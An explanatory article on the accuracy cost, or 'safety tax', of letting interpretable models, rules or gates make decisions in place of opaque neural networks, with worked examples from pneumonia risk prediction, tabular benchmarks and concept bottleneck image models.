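# The safety tax of reserving decisions for legible components of AI systems

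## What does it mean to reserve decisions for legible components, and what is the safety tax?

Reserving decisions for legible components means building an AI system so that people can read the part that chooses its actions. An opaque model, usually a large neural network whose steps from input to output nobody can follow, predicts, proposes or advises, and a legible component then makes the decision. The legible component may be a short list of rules, a simple statistical model, a computer program, or a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows. In a closely related design, a person makes the decision. People can examine a legible component before they give it decision authority, the power to choose the system's actions. However, it may be less accurate, slower or more restrictive than the best opaque model working alone. Writers on AI safety call these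 disadvantages the safety tax, or the alignment tax.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center tried to work out which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. The aim was to lower the cost of care, according to *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule-based decision support models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). The candidate methods included logistic regression (a weighted sum of a patient's findings, converted into a probability), neural networks and systems of learned rules.

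The neural networks predicted best. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which looked back on the results two decades later, reports that the networks reached an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, against 0.77 for logistic regression, and led by about 0.02 on another. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers still judged the networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression.

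The rule learner had exposed the reason. From one of the datasets it derived the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. Doctors know that asthma raises the risk. The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to choose who could go home would have withheld from asthmatics the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

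Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but in one visible weight that the researchers could reverse or set to zero. They could also have repaired the network, for instance by retraining it without asthmatic patients. According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers decided against the network because it might contain other errors that nobody had found yet. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually aggressive care, and the network could have learned, without anyone noticing, that pregnancy lowers risk.

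Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They used an additive model, a newer kind of readable model whose prediction is a sum of separate curves. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns the 1990s researchers had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, but had not confirmed it.

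Turning down the network also carried risks. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) tested a neural network on 686 patients from the project's smaller dataset. A "dire outcome" meant death, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care. Doctors following the network's scores would have sent 394 of these patients home, five of whom had a dire outcome. Doctors actually sent 280 home, and five of those also had a dire outcome. The doctors sent home 18 patients whom they would have admitted based on the network's scores, and three of the 18 had a dire outcome. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some patients might have been better off if doctors had used the network.

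The asthma pattern casts doubt on an assumption behind that comparison. Of the 394 patients, 132 had received hospital care, and Cooper and colleagues assumed that they would have done just as well at home. They stated this openly and thought it reasonable for patients at very low risk. The assumption fails for asthmatics, but a test on old records cannot reveal this, because a low risk score counts as a good prediction even when an asthmatic survived thanks to intensive care. Part of an opaque model's measured advantage may therefore come from shortcuts that would hurt patients if the model were used. Correcting the asthma weight by hand could even lower a readable model's test score while making the model safer.

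### Grades of legibility

The most legible models are those a person can work through from start to finish. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the 14,199 patients. One model needed only nine facts about a patient and ten numerical parameters, few enough to fit on a paper form, and the researchers drew up a preliminary one. Their neural network had about 600 weights. But a model's type does not determine whether a person can follow it. The rule-based models in the same study contained between 90 and 427 rules. A person can read any one of these rules, but hardly anyone could work out what 427 of them, voting together, would predict for the next patient.

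Additive models stand a step further along. A person may be unable to take in the whole, but the whole splits into parts that a person can read one at a time. The version that Caruana and colleagues used has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome, g converts a probability into a risk score, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model had 56 of these graphs. A patient's score is the sum of the values read off the graphs, and one extra point more than doubles the odds of death. Because each graph averages zero over the training patients, an expert can delete one without shifting the average prediction.

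Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, too many to study in full. But for any one patient, a doctor can sort the terms by how much they add to the score, and typically fewer than a hundred matter. Reading the graphs still takes medical knowledge. The asthma graph shows only that the predicted risk falls, and a doctor has to explain why that is alarming.

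Attaching an explanation to an opaque model does not make the model a legible component, because the part that decides remains unreadable. A separate method produces the explanation, which may leave out something the model relies on. Suppose such a method had explained the pneumonia network's score for an elderly patient by age and blood pressure. The explanation could have been correct for that patient without showing how the network used asthma. Such explanations can still help people find faults.

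The same test identifies rules that only appear legible. Anyone can read the rule "Admit the patient if the network's score is above 5%", but the network settles everything important when it computes the score. A component holds decision authority in a useful sense only if people can also check the grounds for its choices.

### Four ways to divide the work

An agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, needs goals, awareness of its situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. A human has all four, but organisations routinely separate them, and designers of AI systems can too. In the pneumonia project, the hospital supplied the goal of safe care at lower cost, a model would have supplied awareness in the form of a risk estimate, a doctor would have turned that estimate into a plan, and the ward would have carried it out. An AI agent that runs on a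 language model may handle everything except the original goal. Reserving decisions for legible components means putting a component that people can read between two of these functions, most often between the plan and the action. Eric Drexler's open agency model applies the same separation to large tasks.

The most direct approach is to replace the opaque model with an interpretable one, which is designed to be readable. The pneumonia researchers did this when they chose logistic regression. The safety tax is any accuracy lost by switching.

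A gate keeps the opaque model but leaves the final decision to a readable rule or program, which can allow the model's proposed action, block it, or substitute a fallback, a simpler behaviour that people already trust. In the hospital, a network might propose discharges while a written rule blocked the discharge of any patient with asthma, with admission as the fallback. The network would remain as accurate as before for patients the rule doesn't cover. The tax comes largely from false denials, where the gate blocks a harmless and useful action, such as discharging a patient with mild asthma who would have done well at home.

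An opaque model can also write a program that makes the decisions. People read and test the program, which then runs without the model. For example, a language model might draft a triage procedure from the medical literature, and doctors might remove the line about asthma before anyone used it. The hospital gives up the model's response to unusual cases that the program doesn't cover.

In the remaining arrangement, a person makes the decision with advice from the model. Cooper and colleagues had this in mind in 1997 when they described a prediction of survival as one factor for a clinician to weigh. The drawbacks are the time it takes the person, the good advice they ignore and the bad advice they accept.

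A person can be held accountable but is not legible in the way a rule list is. A hospital can ask a doctor for reasons, retrain the doctor or bring a complaint. But nobody can read in advance how the doctor will decide, or run the doctor's method unchanged on ten thousand old cases to find its errors. The reasons a doctor gives afterwards, like the explanations attached to an opaque model, are often informative but do not guarantee what will happen next time.

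An opaque model that draws up the options still has some influence over the outcome, because a gate or a doctor shown only those options cannot pick a better one that the model left out.

### Where the idea of a tax comes from

The usual reference for the term "alignment tax" is *Current work in AI alignment*, a talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020), who used it for the cost of insisting on AI systems that try to do what people want. The forum encyclopedia entry *alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of aligned AI relative to unaligned AI. It credits Christiano with separating two responses, which are getting developers to accept the tax, through persuasion or agreements among themselves, and reducing the tax through research. Two contributors to the Alignment Forum, markovial and Dakara, describe the extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned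 system. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and none.

Researchers then began to measure the tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Mann and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, treated alignment as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The project included experiments on alignment taxes in models that write code. Later researchers mostly took the tax to be the difference between a model's benchmark scores before and after safety training.

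Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, gave the notion a mathematical definition. A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in that space, and that each capability, such as reasoning, corresponds to another. Training for safety pushes the representations a limited distance, B. If α is the angle between the safety direction and a single capability direction, the largest safety gain ΔS available for a given change in capability ΔC is

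ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

When the safety and capability directions are at a right angle, safety can rise by the full B while capability stays the same. With many capabilities, Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the capability directions span. It ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), and safety can rise by up to B√(1 − τ) without reducing any capability. That is 90% of B at a tax rate of 0.19 and half of B at a rate of 0.75.

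Because τ is a square, it measures how much safety and capability overlap but not whether they align or conflict. A safety direction that pointed exactly the same way as a capability would score 1, even though a push along it would improve both. Young allows for a "negative tax" of this sort. The theory also describes small adjustments and average behaviour, assumes the right safety direction is known, and has not been tested directly by experiment.

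Young's formulas describe adjusting a single model, so they do not give the safety tax of splitting a system into an opaque part and a legible one. The distinction between two sources of the tax does carry over. One part comes from packing many unrelated features into a limited space, and it shrinks as models grow. The other part comes from the task itself. For example, persuasive and manipulative writing may draw on the same skills, in which case no larger model will separate them.

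Readable models have a similar split. Medical experts in the pneumonia project had divided continuous measurements such as age into bands, because logistic regression could not otherwise fit their nonlinear effects. When Caruana and colleagues gave those bands to their additive model, its AUC fell by about 0.01. Logistic regression, which used the bands, trailed the additive model by only 0.014, so most of that gap may have come from the bands, which a better readable method could do without.

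### Units and baselines

The size of the safety tax depends on how it is measured. If an opaque model is right in 97% of cases and a legible one in 95%, the legible model is about 2% less accurate (2 ÷ 97). But it makes five errors per hundred cases instead of three, which is 67% more (2 ÷ 3). The increase in errors is the more useful measure when each error does harm.

Errors also differ in kind. An unnecessary admission wastes money, while a mistaken discharge can lead to a patient's death. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues tuned their rule learner for cost ratios between the two mistakes ranging from 1 to 80. The 2005 study estimated that each percentage-point reduction in admissions among pneumonia patients in American emergency departments would have saved about $89 million a year at 1994 prices, provided that no additional patients came to harm.

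The safety tax on other systems is measured in other units. When a model improves with more computation, the natural measure is a compute multiplier, which is how many times more computation the legible design needs to match the opaque one. The multiplier has no finite value if the legible design can't match the opaque one with any amount of computation. For agents, the obvious measure is the share of tasks they finish with and without a gate. Delay matters too, whether it is the seconds a check takes or the months safety work adds to development. These units can't be converted into one another without further assumptions, and a gate that doesn't reduce accuracy may still double the time a job takes.

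The choice of baseline can change the result even more. The wide gap that Caruana and colleagues quoted, 0.86 against 0.77, matches one in the 2005 study, which predicted dire outcomes rather than deaths alone. The same study contains much smaller gaps.

| Comparison (AUC) | Opaque | Legible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network and logistic regression, 1,601 training cases | 0.863 | 0.774 | 0.089 |
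| Neural network and logistic regression, 1,200 training cases | 0.866 | 0.828 | 0.038 |
| Neural network and a list of 35 rules, 1,601 training cases | 0.863 | 0.851 | 0.012 |
| Boosted trees and additive model, 14,199-patient dataset | 0.849 | 0.857 | −0.008 |

Logistic regression did worse with 1,601 training cases than with 1,200, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that their method of selecting variables was the cause. More than half of the famous gap may therefore reflect one poorly fitted model. The network's lead over the 35 rules was too small to be statistically significant. In the last row, the readable additive model beat an opaque ensemble of decision trees. That comparison did not include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues reported that the 1990s networks led logistic regression by about 0.02. The same lead here would put a network near 0.86, roughly level with the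 additive model.

The 1997 study had already found that the error rates of all eight models on the larger dataset were within one percentage point of each other. It estimated that reliably distinguishing logistic regression from one of the other models would require about 450,000 patients on average.

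## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up on tables of data?

Hospitals, banks and insurers keep much of their information in tables, and interpretable models do best on this kind of data. On the pneumonia records, an additive model slightly outperformed an opaque ensemble of decision trees. Larger comparisons have produced mixed results. Some researchers find no consistent loss of accuracy, but in the newest benchmark results, a leading interpretable model's error is roughly 20% higher than that of the best opaque models.

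### How an explainable boosting machine works

Most recent comparisons use the explainable boosting machine, or EBM, as the interpretable model. It is a later version of the additive model of curves and heat maps that Caruana and colleagues applied to pneumonia, and it comes with InterpretML, an open-source library from Microsoft.

The fitting program starts by giving everybody the same prediction, the average risk, and then corrects it in thousands of tiny steps. It sorts the values of each input into narrow bins, such as ages 60 to 62. Then it compares the current predictions with the true outcomes and fits a very small decision tree to the errors, using a single input, say age. The tree might show that the predictions are too low for patients over 75. The program adds a small fraction of that correction to the age curve, updates everyone's prediction and moves on to the next input. After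 the last input it returns to age. Because the steps are tiny and every round covers every input, the program splits a pattern's effect among inputs that carry similar information. It stops when further rounds no longer improve its predictions for patients whose data it left out of the fitting.

All the trees that used age now add up to one step-shaped curve, as do the trees for every other input, so a lookup table for each input can replace the trees and give the same answers. The program then freezes the curves and estimates, for each pair of inputs, how much of the remaining error a simple grid over the two would remove. It keeps the most useful pairs and fits their heat maps in the same small steps. Usually it repeats the whole procedure on several random subsets of the data and averages the results, which smooths the curves and shows how uncertain each one is.

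A person can work out an EBM's prediction by looking up the contribution of each feature and adding these to a baseline. Suppose an EBM for pneumonia deaths has a baseline of −2.5, or a risk of about 8%. One patient's age adds 0.9, low blood pressure adds 0.6 and asthma subtracts 0.3. The total is −1.3, and the risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.3), or about 21%. A doctor who spots the misleading asthma term can remove it, which raises the total to −1.0 and the risk to about 27%.

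An EBM can't represent a pattern that depends on three or more inputs at once, such as a drug that harms only elderly patients with kidney disease. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, work out what a simpler additive model, with curves but no heat maps, must lose. Let f be the pattern to reproduce and f_add the best approximation to it that uses only curves. The share of the variation in f that the curves capture is

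R² = 1 − E[(f − f_add)²] ÷ Var(f)

If the inputs are independent, the missing share consists entirely of interactions, meaning effects of one input that depend on another. When interactions make up half the variation, even perfect curves capture only the other half. Heat maps recover the interactions between two inputs. In real tables the inputs are usually correlated, so the formula no longer sets an exact limit, but an additive model still gives up little accuracy when most of the pattern lies in single inputs and pairs.

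### The argument that the trade-off is a myth

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Rudin called the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability largely a myth for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of previous arrests. On such data, Rudin argued, complicated models are usually little more accurate than simple ones. People who can read a model also find mistakes in it and in the data, so the finished system may be more accurate.

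Rudin's work with Lesia Semenova, Ronald Parr and others offers a reason to expect this. Many outcomes are noisy. Two patients with identical records can fare differently, and no model that sees only the records can be right about both. The lowest achievable error is then well above zero, and many different models come close to it. The researchers call this group the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If F is a large class of models, L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model in the class, the Rashomon set contains every f in F for which

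L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where θ is a small tolerance. The larger the set, the likelier it is to include a simple model.

As a toy example, suppose that one model in a thousand falls within the tolerance, and that the simple models behave like 10,000 random draws from the large class. The chance that no simple model falls within the tolerance is then 0.999^10,000, or less than 1 in 20,000.

The argument's weak point is its assumption of random draws, because simple models resemble one another and tend to fail together. If a disease depends on a combination of four genes, for example, no EBM will capture it fully. A larger dataset can also reveal small differences between models that seemed equally good. The 1997 pneumonia study fits Rudin's picture well, since eight models had error rates within one percentage point of each other. The reasoning makes such cases plausible, but only measurements can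 show how common they are.

### Comparisons that favour interpretable models

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. They searched widely for good settings for every method, using 68,500 runs in total, or about 245 for each method on each dataset. They also examined the additive models' graphs to judge how readable they are. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tables of data.

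That conclusion rules out only the claim that an interpretable model must always be less accurate. Interpretable models could still be less accurate on average, or much less accurate on particular datasets. The conclusion also applies only to the opaque methods in common use at the time of the comparison.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, covered far more data but compared interpretable methods with one another. They tested nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, and seven on 79 classification datasets, where the task is to predict one of two categories. Four methods, including the EBM, were tested on both. On regression, the EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best fairly consistently. On classification, the methods' scores overlapped heavily and had no stable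 ranking. The researchers could not reliably predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best.

The classification result fits the many-good-models reasoning, at least among interpretable models. A team with a new classification problem has to try several of them. But Billa and colleagues included no opaque models, so their results cannot show how much accuracy interpretable models give up as a group. They use "interpretability tax" to mean training time. Methods that search for a very compact model, such as the smallest decision tree that fits well, took significantly longer to train. Developers spend this extra time while building the model and can then use it indefinitely.

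### TabArena and the new opaque models

*TabArena*, a benchmark whose maintainers add new methods as developers submit them, includes stronger opaque competitors. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They excluded, among others, duplicates, tables without a real prediction task, and data with quality or licensing problems. They tried about 200 settings for most methods and trained about 25 million models in all. The EBM had a slight advantage because a few of its training runs continued past the one-hour limit that stopped other methods.

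The maintainers measure how far each method is from the best result on a dataset. They call this improvability, and it is simply a gap in error:

gap = (method's error − lowest error of any method) ÷ method's error × 100%

For tasks with two categories, error means 1 − AUC. For regression, it is the root-mean-square error, which measures how far predictions typically miss. For tasks with more categories, it is log loss, which penalises a model for giving the true category a low probability. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.90 and the best method has 0.92, their errors are 0.10 and 0.08, so the EBM's gap is 20%.

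In the June 2025 results, the EBM had an average gap of 14.4%, compared with 6.4% for the leader, a neural network called RealMLP. If each method's gap were the same on every dataset, the EBM's error would be about 9% larger than RealMLP's. Even RealMLP's average gap was above zero because no method had the lowest error on every dataset. Some version of the EBM had the lowest error on two of the 51 datasets.

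Both averages are for blends of several tuned versions of one model. A blend of EBMs is harder to read than a single EBM, which has only one set of graphs. But the gap for a single EBM was only slightly larger, at 15.0% with the best settings and 16.0% with the default ones. The EBM blend was also faster, scoring a thousand rows in 0.2 seconds, while RealMLP took about 10 seconds.

Tabular foundation models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report from Prior Labs, which makes one such model. Boosted trees, the default choice for decades, are large sets of decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many or all of them artificial. Given the labelled rows of a new table and the rows to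 predict, they fill in the missing labels without further training.

Foundation models are also harder to examine than the older methods. TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, and its prediction for one patient depends on those parameters and on the whole table of earlier patients.

*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes TabArena's full ranking as of October 2026. The blended EBM's gap had grown to 20.6%. The foundation model LimiX-2 had the smallest, at 3.3%.

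The EBM's gap can grow even if its accuracy stays the same, because a new method can lower the best error on a dataset but never raise it. The gaps of older methods therefore never shrink when new ones are added. The gap of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) with default settings grew from 21.0% to 28.0%. The gap of RealMLP, the leading opaque model in June 2025, grew from 6.4% to 15.1%, which is larger than the EBM's gap was that June. Extra entries can also widen the gaps even if none of them is truly better, because the lowest of 99 measured errors is often low partly through luck.

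TabArena also ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess. Elo depends only on which of two methods does better on each dataset. If one method's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected win rate is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In October 2026 the EBM had a rating of 1,254, and Kumo-Tabular, the highest-rated foundation model, had 1,957. The difference of 703 points implies that Kumo-Tabular beats the EBM about 98% of the time.

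The win rate counts a win by 0.001 of AUC as much as a win by 0.1, so a method that was only slightly better on every dataset would win every time. The average gaps suggest that the EBM's error was about 20% larger than Kumo-Tabular's. At that ratio, the EBM would reach an AUC of about 0.904 on a task where Kumo-Tabular reached 0.92.

Ratings also change as the maintainers add new methods. They fix the default random forest at 1,000 points and calculate all other ratings relative to it. Between the two rankings, the EBM's rating fell from 1,292 to 1,254, but RealMLP's lead over it shrank from 277 points to 221.

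### Using both kinds of model

A designer does not have to choose one kind of model for every case. A hybrid model sends some cases to an interpretable model and the rest to an opaque one. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, write such a system as

h(x) = h_s(x) if x is in Ω, and h_c(x) otherwise

Here h_s is the simple model, h_c is the complex, opaque one, and Ω is the set of cases that the simple model handles. In the paper's method, HybridCORELS, the simple model is a short list of rules. A case that matches a rule gets that rule's answer, and any other case goes to h_c.

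Ferry and colleagues define a system's transparency as the share of cases that the simple model decides. Designers can plot accuracy against transparency to see the safety tax at each level. Suppose 60% of cases are easy, and the simple and opaque models each get 2% of them wrong. On the hard 40%, the opaque model gets 9.5% wrong and the simple one 14.5%. The opaque model alone has an overall error rate of 5%. Giving the easy cases to the simple model leaves that rate unchanged, so there is no safety tax at 60% transparency. Giving it every case raises the rate to 7%, a tax of two percentage points.

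Letting a simple model make some of the decisions can even improve accuracy. In an example from Ferry and colleagues, a model has to colour 36 small squares in one of two colours, which allows 2^36 patterns. If a simple model colours the middle of the grid in four larger blocks, only 2^24 patterns remain. With fewer patterns to choose from, the system is less able to fit noise in its training data. Their mathematical analysis finds a best level of transparency, which rises with the amount of training data and falls as the opaque model becomes more complex. They warn that the analysis rests on a loose bound, so designers have to find the best level by experiment. In their experiments, HybridCORELS used rules to decide some of the cases and did as well as an opaque model alone, and sometimes better.

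The share of legible decisions doesn't show which cases they cover. The opaque model still decides the cases that no rule covers, and these may be the unusual ones where hidden errors do the most harm. For example, a hybrid model for pneumonia would protect asthmatics only if a sound rule covered them.

Selbæk and Hammer prefer letting an opaque model decide everything and explaining it afterwards. They tested four kinds of opaque model and an additive model made of smooth curves. On the classification datasets, the average AUC was 0.917 for the opaque models, 0.900 for the additive model and 0.883 for a plain linear model. Using curves instead of straight lines therefore closed half the gap between the linear model and the opaque ones. On a single dataset, scores of 0.917 and 0.900 would be a 17% gap by TabArena's formula.

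Selbæk and Hammer then tested how much information an explanation contains. They used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs, to draw a curve for every input of the opaque model, and added up the curves to make a new predictor. This procedure fits nothing except a baseline, unlike distillation, in which engineers train a readable model to imitate an opaque one. The new predictor reached an AUC of 0.895, almost as high as the additive model's. They conclude that people can keep the accuracy of the opaque model and still learn nearly everything that the additive model would have shown them.

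However, curves can forecast the outcome well without fully describing the model. The SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variation in the opaque models' own outputs. The remaining 20% still affects decisions, and a person who reads only the curves cannot see it. It could hide a mistake that affects only young asthmatics, for example. An additive model's graphs show the whole model. Selbæk and Hammer say that the choice also depends on whether people can audit and contest decisions, which their scores do not measure.

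The 1.7-point difference is also only a rough estimate of the tax. The additive model had no heat maps for pairs of inputs, so an EBM might have done better. The 0.917 is an average over four opaque models, and picking the best one for each dataset would have raised it.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of competitor explains most of the disagreement. The table below compares the blended EBM with other methods in the October 2026 TabArena results. The older methods are also tuned and blended, while the three foundation models at the bottom use their default settings. The last column is approximate because it assumes each method's gap is the same on every dataset.

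| Compared with | Average gap | Expected win rate against the EBM | EBM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 33.8% | 18% | 17% smaller |
| Random forest | 22.7% | 39% | 3% smaller |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 17.8% | 65% | 4% larger |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 17.1% | 71% | 4% larger |
| RealMLP | 15.1% | 78% | 7% larger |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 7.6% | 97% | 16% larger |
| Kumo-Tabular | 4.4% | 98% | 20% larger |
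| LimiX-2 | 3.3% | 98% | 22% larger |

The EBM gives up little or no accuracy compared with the opaque methods that most organisations have used for years. Its error is about 2% larger than XGBoost's on classification and about 6% larger on regression. This is consistent with what Kruschel and colleagues found, and with Rudin's view of the models available in 2019. But the EBM is clearly less accurate on average than the foundation models of late 2026, so it would be wrong to call the loss a myth. The ranking also changes quickly. Prior Labs reported in September 2026 that TabPFN-3.5 was first on TabArena, but it was fourth in the October table.

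The choice of interpretable model also matters. Linear and logistic regression have roughly 20% more error than the EBM, which is about the same as the gap between the EBM and Kumo-Tabular. A study that uses logistic regression to represent all interpretable models will therefore greatly overstate the tax.

The disagreement also comes partly from the choice of metric. The same pair of models can differ by a 98% win rate, a 20% larger error and less than two points of AUC. A hospital needs to know how many more patients would be harmed if it used the interpretable model, and none of these metrics measures that.

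TabArena also doesn't test models on cases that differ from their training data, though organisations often face this situation. It uses only datasets where a random split into training and test rows makes sense, so the test cases resemble the training cases. A hospital may instead use a model on patients from another region, or years after training. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, includes tests of this kind. Prior Labs reports that earlier foundation models fell behind well-tuned conventional models on them, and that conventional neural networks still did best on new groups and later periods when the largest tables were included. The BeyondArena ranking that Cheng and colleagues printed covers 41 methods, but not the EBM.

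## How much does legibility cost in models of images and language?

Interpretable models do well on tables because each column already means something, such as a patient's age, so a doctor can read a curve for it. Nobody can read a curve for one pixel of an X-ray, because the same pixel may show a rib in one picture and lung tissue in the next if the patient stands slightly to the left. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but their meaning depends on the words around them. A model that added up a separate score for each word would treat "no sign of pneumonia" much like "sign of pneumonia".

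An image or language model has to work out its own intermediate variables, such as shapes or topics, and neural networks do this in ways that people can't follow. Researchers have tried to make those variables readable, to simplify the connections within networks, and to train networks to write answers that are easy to check. The measured penalty ranges from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in computation. The smallest penalties tend to come from designs in which an opaque part still does most of the processing.

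### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts and then decides from that list alone. Researchers had tried this on faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon overtook the approach. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it. The model has the form f(g(x)), where g is a neural network that turns an image x into concept scores, and f turns those scores into a decision. If g scores a flaw in an X-ray as a bone spur, a radiologist who notices the error can correct the score, and f will recalculate the diagnosis.

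Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The bottleneck did slightly better than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 grades against 0.441. The second was to identify 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The ordinary network got 17.5% of the birds wrong. A bottleneck got 24.3% wrong when the researchers trained g first and f afterwards. Training both together cut this to 19.9%, because the researchers could also use mistakes about the species to adjust the concept scores.

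Only the last step of such a model is legible. For the birds, f was a weighted sum that a person can read. For the X-rays, f was a small neural network with just ten inputs. In both cases g was opaque. A person can look at a photograph and check whether the wing is red, but can't see how g classified it as red.

### Hidden information in the concepts

Joint training makes the model more accurate, but it can also change what the concept scores mean. Scores are numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, so if g gives "red wing" a score of 0.83 for one species and 0.86 for another, the second stage, f, can learn to tell the species apart by that difference, which has nothing to do with wings. Researchers call this leakage. Leakage also undermines corrections, because a person who looks at the wing and changes the score to 1 is altering a number that f uses for something other than wing color.

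Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, estimated how much of the accuracy on the bird photographs the concepts could explain. They trained classifiers directly on the attributes that human annotators had marked in each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, while widely used concept models score above 70%. Not all of the difference is leakage, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and a network may notice shades of colour that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

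The usual training labels make leakage more likely. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. These labels contradict the annotator's judgement of the individual photograph in about 18% of cases, often because the leg or tail they describe isn't visible. A network that recognises the species can therefore match every attribute label without detecting any of the attributes.

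Saralajew and colleagues then limited what each concept score could depend on. With a network that saw the whole photograph, the scores were enough to identify 72% of the birds. When each score could depend only on a patch 33 pixels wide, the figure fell to 43%, close to what the human annotations support. Adding joint training raised it to 55% but cut the accuracy of the concept scores from 90% to 71%.

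They also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In a popular variant, the concept embedding model, the score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. The patch-based model responded much more strongly, but not always to the right part. When trained on the species-wide labels, it often based its predictions about the body, wings and tail on the head.

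The 2020 joint model had a tax of 2.4 percentage points on these photographs. The drop from 72% to 43% suggests that a bottleneck whose scores carried little information beyond their names would lose far more. But small patches also hide legitimate evidence, such as a bird's overall shape, so the drop is not a clean estimate of the tax. A list of attributes that are easier to see and better at separating species would also lower the tax.

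Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a more basic fault in several newer designs, which save on human annotation. A language model suggests the concepts, and a model trained on pictures and captions scores each image against them. Many of these designs calculate the concept scores as weighted sums of the image features z, and the decision as weighted sums of the scores. Two such steps in a row are equivalent to one:

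W_f (W_c z) = (W_f W_c) z = W z

With enough concepts, the second step can undo whatever the first one did, so the concepts' names make no difference. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law. Both versions still correctly classified more than 85% of images from a set covering 100 categories of everyday objects and animals.

They fixed this by putting a nonlinear step inside the concept predictor, so that the two stages no longer collapse into one. Replacing the concepts with random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, which shows that the choice of concepts had begun to matter. They also trained the bottleneck to imitate an opaque classifier, which recovered some accuracy. The table gives error rates for the 2020 bird models and then for the repaired design.

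| Task and design | Opaque error | Bottleneck error | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, stages trained separately | 17.5% | 24.3% | 39% |
| Birds, stages trained together | 17.5% | 19.9% | 14% |
| 365 kinds of place, older image network | 52.7% | 64.6% | 23% |
| 100 categories, older image network | 8.7% | 14.5% | 67% |
| The same, with a better concept scorer | 8.7% | 9.9% | 14% |
| 100 categories, best image network and scorer | 3.4% | 3.9% | 12% |

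Better components reduced the tax on the 100 categories from almost six percentage points to less than half a point. But Tapli and colleagues say that researchers still need to check models trained by imitation for leakage. The lowest figure in the table may partly reflect information that the concept names don't describe.

### Weight-sparse transformers

A more ambitious approach is to make the inside of the network readable. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each neuron exchanges signals with many others and often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron must represent several.

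In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made this kind of sharing difficult by training transformers in which most of the weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection, are zero. After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number it keeps. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remains. Each neuron then has few connections, so training favors keeping a concept in one place.

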